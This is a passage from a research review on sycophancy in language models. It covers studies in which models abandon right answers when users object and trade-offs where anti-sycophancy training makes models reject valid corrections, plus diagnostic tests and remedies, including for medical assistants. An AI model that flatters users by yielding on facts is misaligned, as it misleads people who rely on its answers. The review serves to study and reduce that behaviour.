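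Newer models show the same problem, though less uniformly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* used DPO to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep right answers under pressure. In Qwen3-8B the training failed, and yielding rose on all four question sets. In the other three models yielding fell on every set, but in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the models also became worse at correcting their errors when shown evidence, either as a reference note or as the user's claim. The largest loss was in Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions, where yielding fell by 33 points, but corrections fell by 54 points with the note and 49 with the user's claim.

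The damage was not always greatest where the model knew least. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the same Llama model yielded 42 points less often and corrected itself about 10 points more often. Training on pressure and evidence together also helped, but in seven of 16 cases it did not improve both behaviours.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models respond to corrections from users who are hesitant but right. Three models that had learned to disagree with users accepted 27–47% of these corrections, compared with 61–75% for the same models when they were only told to think step by step. There is no figure for the models without either treatment, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

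#### Why resistance and correction fall together

Steering a model to keep its answers can make it less likely to correct wrong answers as well as less likely to abandon right ones. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) steered Qwen3-4B to keep its answers when a user asked whether it was sure. The share of right answers that it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers that it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not improve. Lee then steered only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points because the classifier was poor at identifying right answers. A perfect classifier would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points.

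Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a related side effect of steering Llama 3 8B against agreement. The steering nearly eliminated agreement on matters of taste, where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also made the model 20% less likely to agree with plain facts, such as the Earth being round.

Sycophancy and following reliable sources depend partly on the same weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes an experiment in which researchers chose 1,000 weights in each of two open models, only for their role in sycophancy, and set them to zero. The models kept their general abilities but also responded less to experts, textbooks and tool results, even when these were right. When the researchers instead chose weights for their role in following reliable sources, about a third were the same.

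#### When giving way is worth it

Lee gives a simple rule for when objections help overall. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after an objection, and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Objections raise a model's accuracy when a, the share of its answers that were right at first, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. With full replies, Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. After objections, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points.

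If those rates stayed the same on other questions, objections would raise accuracy by about 15 points where the model started at 50% and lower it by about 8 points where it started at 90%. Teaching the model to ignore objections would therefore reduce accuracy most on the subjects it knows least. This is only a calculation, because the experiments on overcorrection separated right answers from wrong ones but did not compare unsure models with sure ones.

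### Adding knowledge to a model that gives up what it knows

More knowledge protects an answer only if the model relies on it when challenged. Yao and colleagues found that several released models gave up nearly all of their firmest answers when a user named an alternative. Lee found that even after a bare objection, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, and Olmo 2 7B abandoned 12.8%. New pharmacology text might raise many more answers to that level of confidence, but the model would still abandon about one in nine of them if it treated them like the old ones.

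Comparing models of different sizes indirectly tests whether more knowledge reduces yielding, because larger models usually know more. Among the base models that De Marez and colleagues tested, larger ones favored right answers more strongly, but flip rates showed no clear relation to size, and the larger models' answers tended to move slightly further under pressure. Among post-trained models, larger ones flipped less often. However, models of different sizes differ in much more than knowledge, and these tests presented the claim before the model answered, so they don't show how a better-informed model would respond to an objection.

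If a model yields because it has learned to agree, adding knowledge probably does little direct harm. The developer pays for an assistant that answers more questions correctly but abandons its answers as readily as before. Higher accuracy on ordinary benchmarks could hide this problem.

### Two assistants with the same flip rate

An invented example shows how a developer might avoid these mistakes. Assistants A and B each answer 1,000 medical questions, and a user then suggests a wrong alternative to each answer. Before the user's suggestions, 700 of each assistant's answers have a large lead and 300 have a small one.

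| | Yielded on firm answers | Yielded on loose answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 56 of 700 (8%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 191 |
| Assistant B | 133 of 700 (19%) | 57 of 300 (19%) | 190 |

If the developer could make every loose answer as steady as the firm ones, A would yield 80 times instead of 191, while B would still yield 190 times. Adding knowledge is therefore worth trying for A, but it would be pointless for B.

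A's pattern doesn't prove that missing knowledge is the whole cause, because a constant push from users would also overturn loosely held answers more often than firm ones. The developer should first measure how strongly the user's message pushes against answers held equally firmly. Perhaps A's loose answers lead by about 1 in log-odds and the message takes away about 1, which would be reasonable if users were right 73% of the time. Or perhaps both figures are about 4, and a push that large would be reasonable only if users were right 98% of the time. Either could produce the same 45%, but in the first case A mainly needs knowledge, and in the second it gives users far too much weight.

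The next test compares a bare objection with a neutral request such as "Please give your final answer." If 40 of A's loose answers also change after the neutral request, those changes are instability, not yielding. The model should be free to write a full reply. When Lee raised the limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers instead of 12.3%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. Objections clearly helped under the longer limit, though they had seemed slightly harmful under the shorter one.

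Testing the base model shows whether it already tended to yield before post-training. The developer should use a plain format in which the base model can answer the questions, and test claims made before the answer separately from objections made after it.

Finally, the developer can attribute the same wrong answer to a reliable source and an unreliable one. If both have the same effect, the model is not weighing evidence, even if it rarely changes its answer.

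Yao and colleagues describe a good result as a model that keeps firm answers after a bare objection, gives a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and yields less the more firmly it held an answer. None of their checkpoints did all three, but each behavior appeared in some of them, so the goals don't seem to conflict.

### Choosing a first remedy

The table gives a starting point for choosing a remedy from the results of these tests. Its entries are inferences from the evidence on causes and remedies, and no one has tested the scheme as a whole.

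| Pattern of results | Likely cause | First remedy | Result that would show the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly loose answers flip, the push is modest, and unreliable sources have little effect | Missing knowledge | A reference source, or training to abstain | Answers flip as often with the fact in the prompt |
| Firm answers flip after a bare objection, but not in the base model | Capitulation learned in post-training | New SFT or preference data that also includes valid corrections | The base model capitulates too when the format suits it |
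| The push is large everywhere, but only loose answers flip | Learned agreement and missing knowledge together | Training against pressure on known facts, and a reference source for the rest | The push shrinks, but loose answers flip as often |
| A claim in the prompt moves the base model and the released model about equally | Deference learned in pretraining | Training to weigh sources, or rewriting claims as questions | The released model follows the user far more than a third party, and the base model does not |
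| The model repeats an answer that other models contradict, then drops it | A knowledge gap hidden by high confidence | A reference source | The reference confirms the model's first answer |
| Answers change as often after a neutral request | Instability | Longer replies, or a vote over several samples | Objections cause extra changes in a larger test |

Yielding probably often has both causes, since Huang and Zhang found a substantial amount of it when models had wavered and also when they had seemed certain. Treating only one cause would leave much of the yielding in place.

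When a model has learned deference in pretraining, the remedy should make it more selective about whom it believes rather than remove the deference altogether, because retrieval also depends on it.

It also helps to distinguish right answers that become wrong from wrong answers that change to other wrong answers. *PARROT* (2025) reports a case in which models followed false claims 80% of the time. Changes from right to wrong made up 54%, and changes from one wrong answer to another made up 17%. In the second group, training the models to keep their original answers would have preserved errors.

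### Testing without weights or earlier checkpoints

A hospital that buys access to an assistant usually can't read its log-odds or test its base model. It can still sample each answer repeatedly before objecting, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. It can also replay a conversation with and without the user's objection. Huang and Zhang did this about 760,000 times with eleven frontier models. The models that yielded most to a user who asserted the opposite verdict were not generally those that yielded most to one who only challenged the answer, so a buyer should test both kinds of objection.

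Testing a model by changing the source of a claim also needs no special access. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports such tests on two versions of GPT-5.6 and on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All four followed a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. When the user and the source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's.

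The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that the models agreed to please whoever was reading. It doesn't rule out learned agreement, because a habit learned by pleasing raters could persist when no rater is present.

A buyer should be wary of choosing a model on its yielding rate alone. In the same study, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic, but it was also far less willing to accept good corrections. Firmer initial answers could explain part of the difference.

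Outside tests still can't measure large leads precisely or identify the training stage where a model learned to yield. A developer planning to retrain the model needs to know that stage, but a buyer rarely does.

### A clinician's assistant and a patient's assistant

How much an assistant should yield depends on who is objecting and on the consequences of a mistake. A pharmacist's disagreement about a drug interaction is usually better evidence than a patient's. But patients know things that the assistant can't, such as which tablets they took this morning, so an assistant for patients should accept a correction about the patient's own circumstances much more readily than one about pharmacology.

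Even when two assistants hold the same belief, they may need to act differently. Take the pharmacist whose disagreement lowered the probability of "dangerous" from 80% to 31%. If wrongly approving a combination is C times as costly as wrongly warning against it, the assistant should approve only when:

probability of "safe" > C / (C + 1)

For a hospital pharmacist who will check the result, C might be 2, so the threshold is 67% and the assistant can approve at 69%. For a patient at home who may act on the answer at once, C might be 20, so the threshold is 95% and the assistant should keep warning, even if the patient accurately reports what the pharmacist said. These values of C are invented, and a developer would need clinical advice to set real ones.

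A patient's assistant can be cautious without ignoring evidence. It can say that the pharmacist's opinion makes the combination more likely to be safe, and still advise the patient not to take it until someone has checked. Claimed expertise is another problem, because anyone can type "I'm a doctor". When the stakes are high, the system could rely on a verified login instead.

### Does the cause have to be known?

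If a remedy takes little effort and can be undone, a developer can just try it. *FIGS* describes a system prompt that told models to hold their position under pressure while responding warmly to what users disclosed. The prompt cut sycophancy from 64% to 25% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 8% in GPT-6 Astra, with similar gains in two other models, though no one had diagnosed the cause. The models did not become worse at offering support where it was due. But the researchers had tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect.

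Balanced training also makes diagnosis less important. It improved both resistance and acceptance in Llama 3.1 70B, although nobody had established why the model yielded. The developer still has to measure both, because a remedy that passes only a test of whether the model abandons right answers could be any of the failures described above.

The result of a trial still depends on which questions it includes. A remedy that makes the model hold more firmly to its answers could do well on common drugs and fail on rare ones, and a developer with no idea of the cause might not think to test the rare ones. Knowing the cause also matters more when the remedy takes longer to apply, since a prompt takes minutes to change but new pretraining data can take months.

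Retraining also requires knowing which stage to change, and a developer who relies on results from another model could easily choose the wrong one. Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised capitulation in Olmo 3 but lowered it in Tülu 3. The stage can also depend on the subject. When Yang and colleagues tested Tülu 3's agreement with opinions, they found that DPO raised it mainly on philosophical questions, which SFT had hardly affected.

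Developers can test some expensive remedies on a small scale first. Before collecting pharmacology text for a new round of pretraining, for example, a developer can paste the missing facts into the prompt, object to the model's answers, and see whether it sticks to them.
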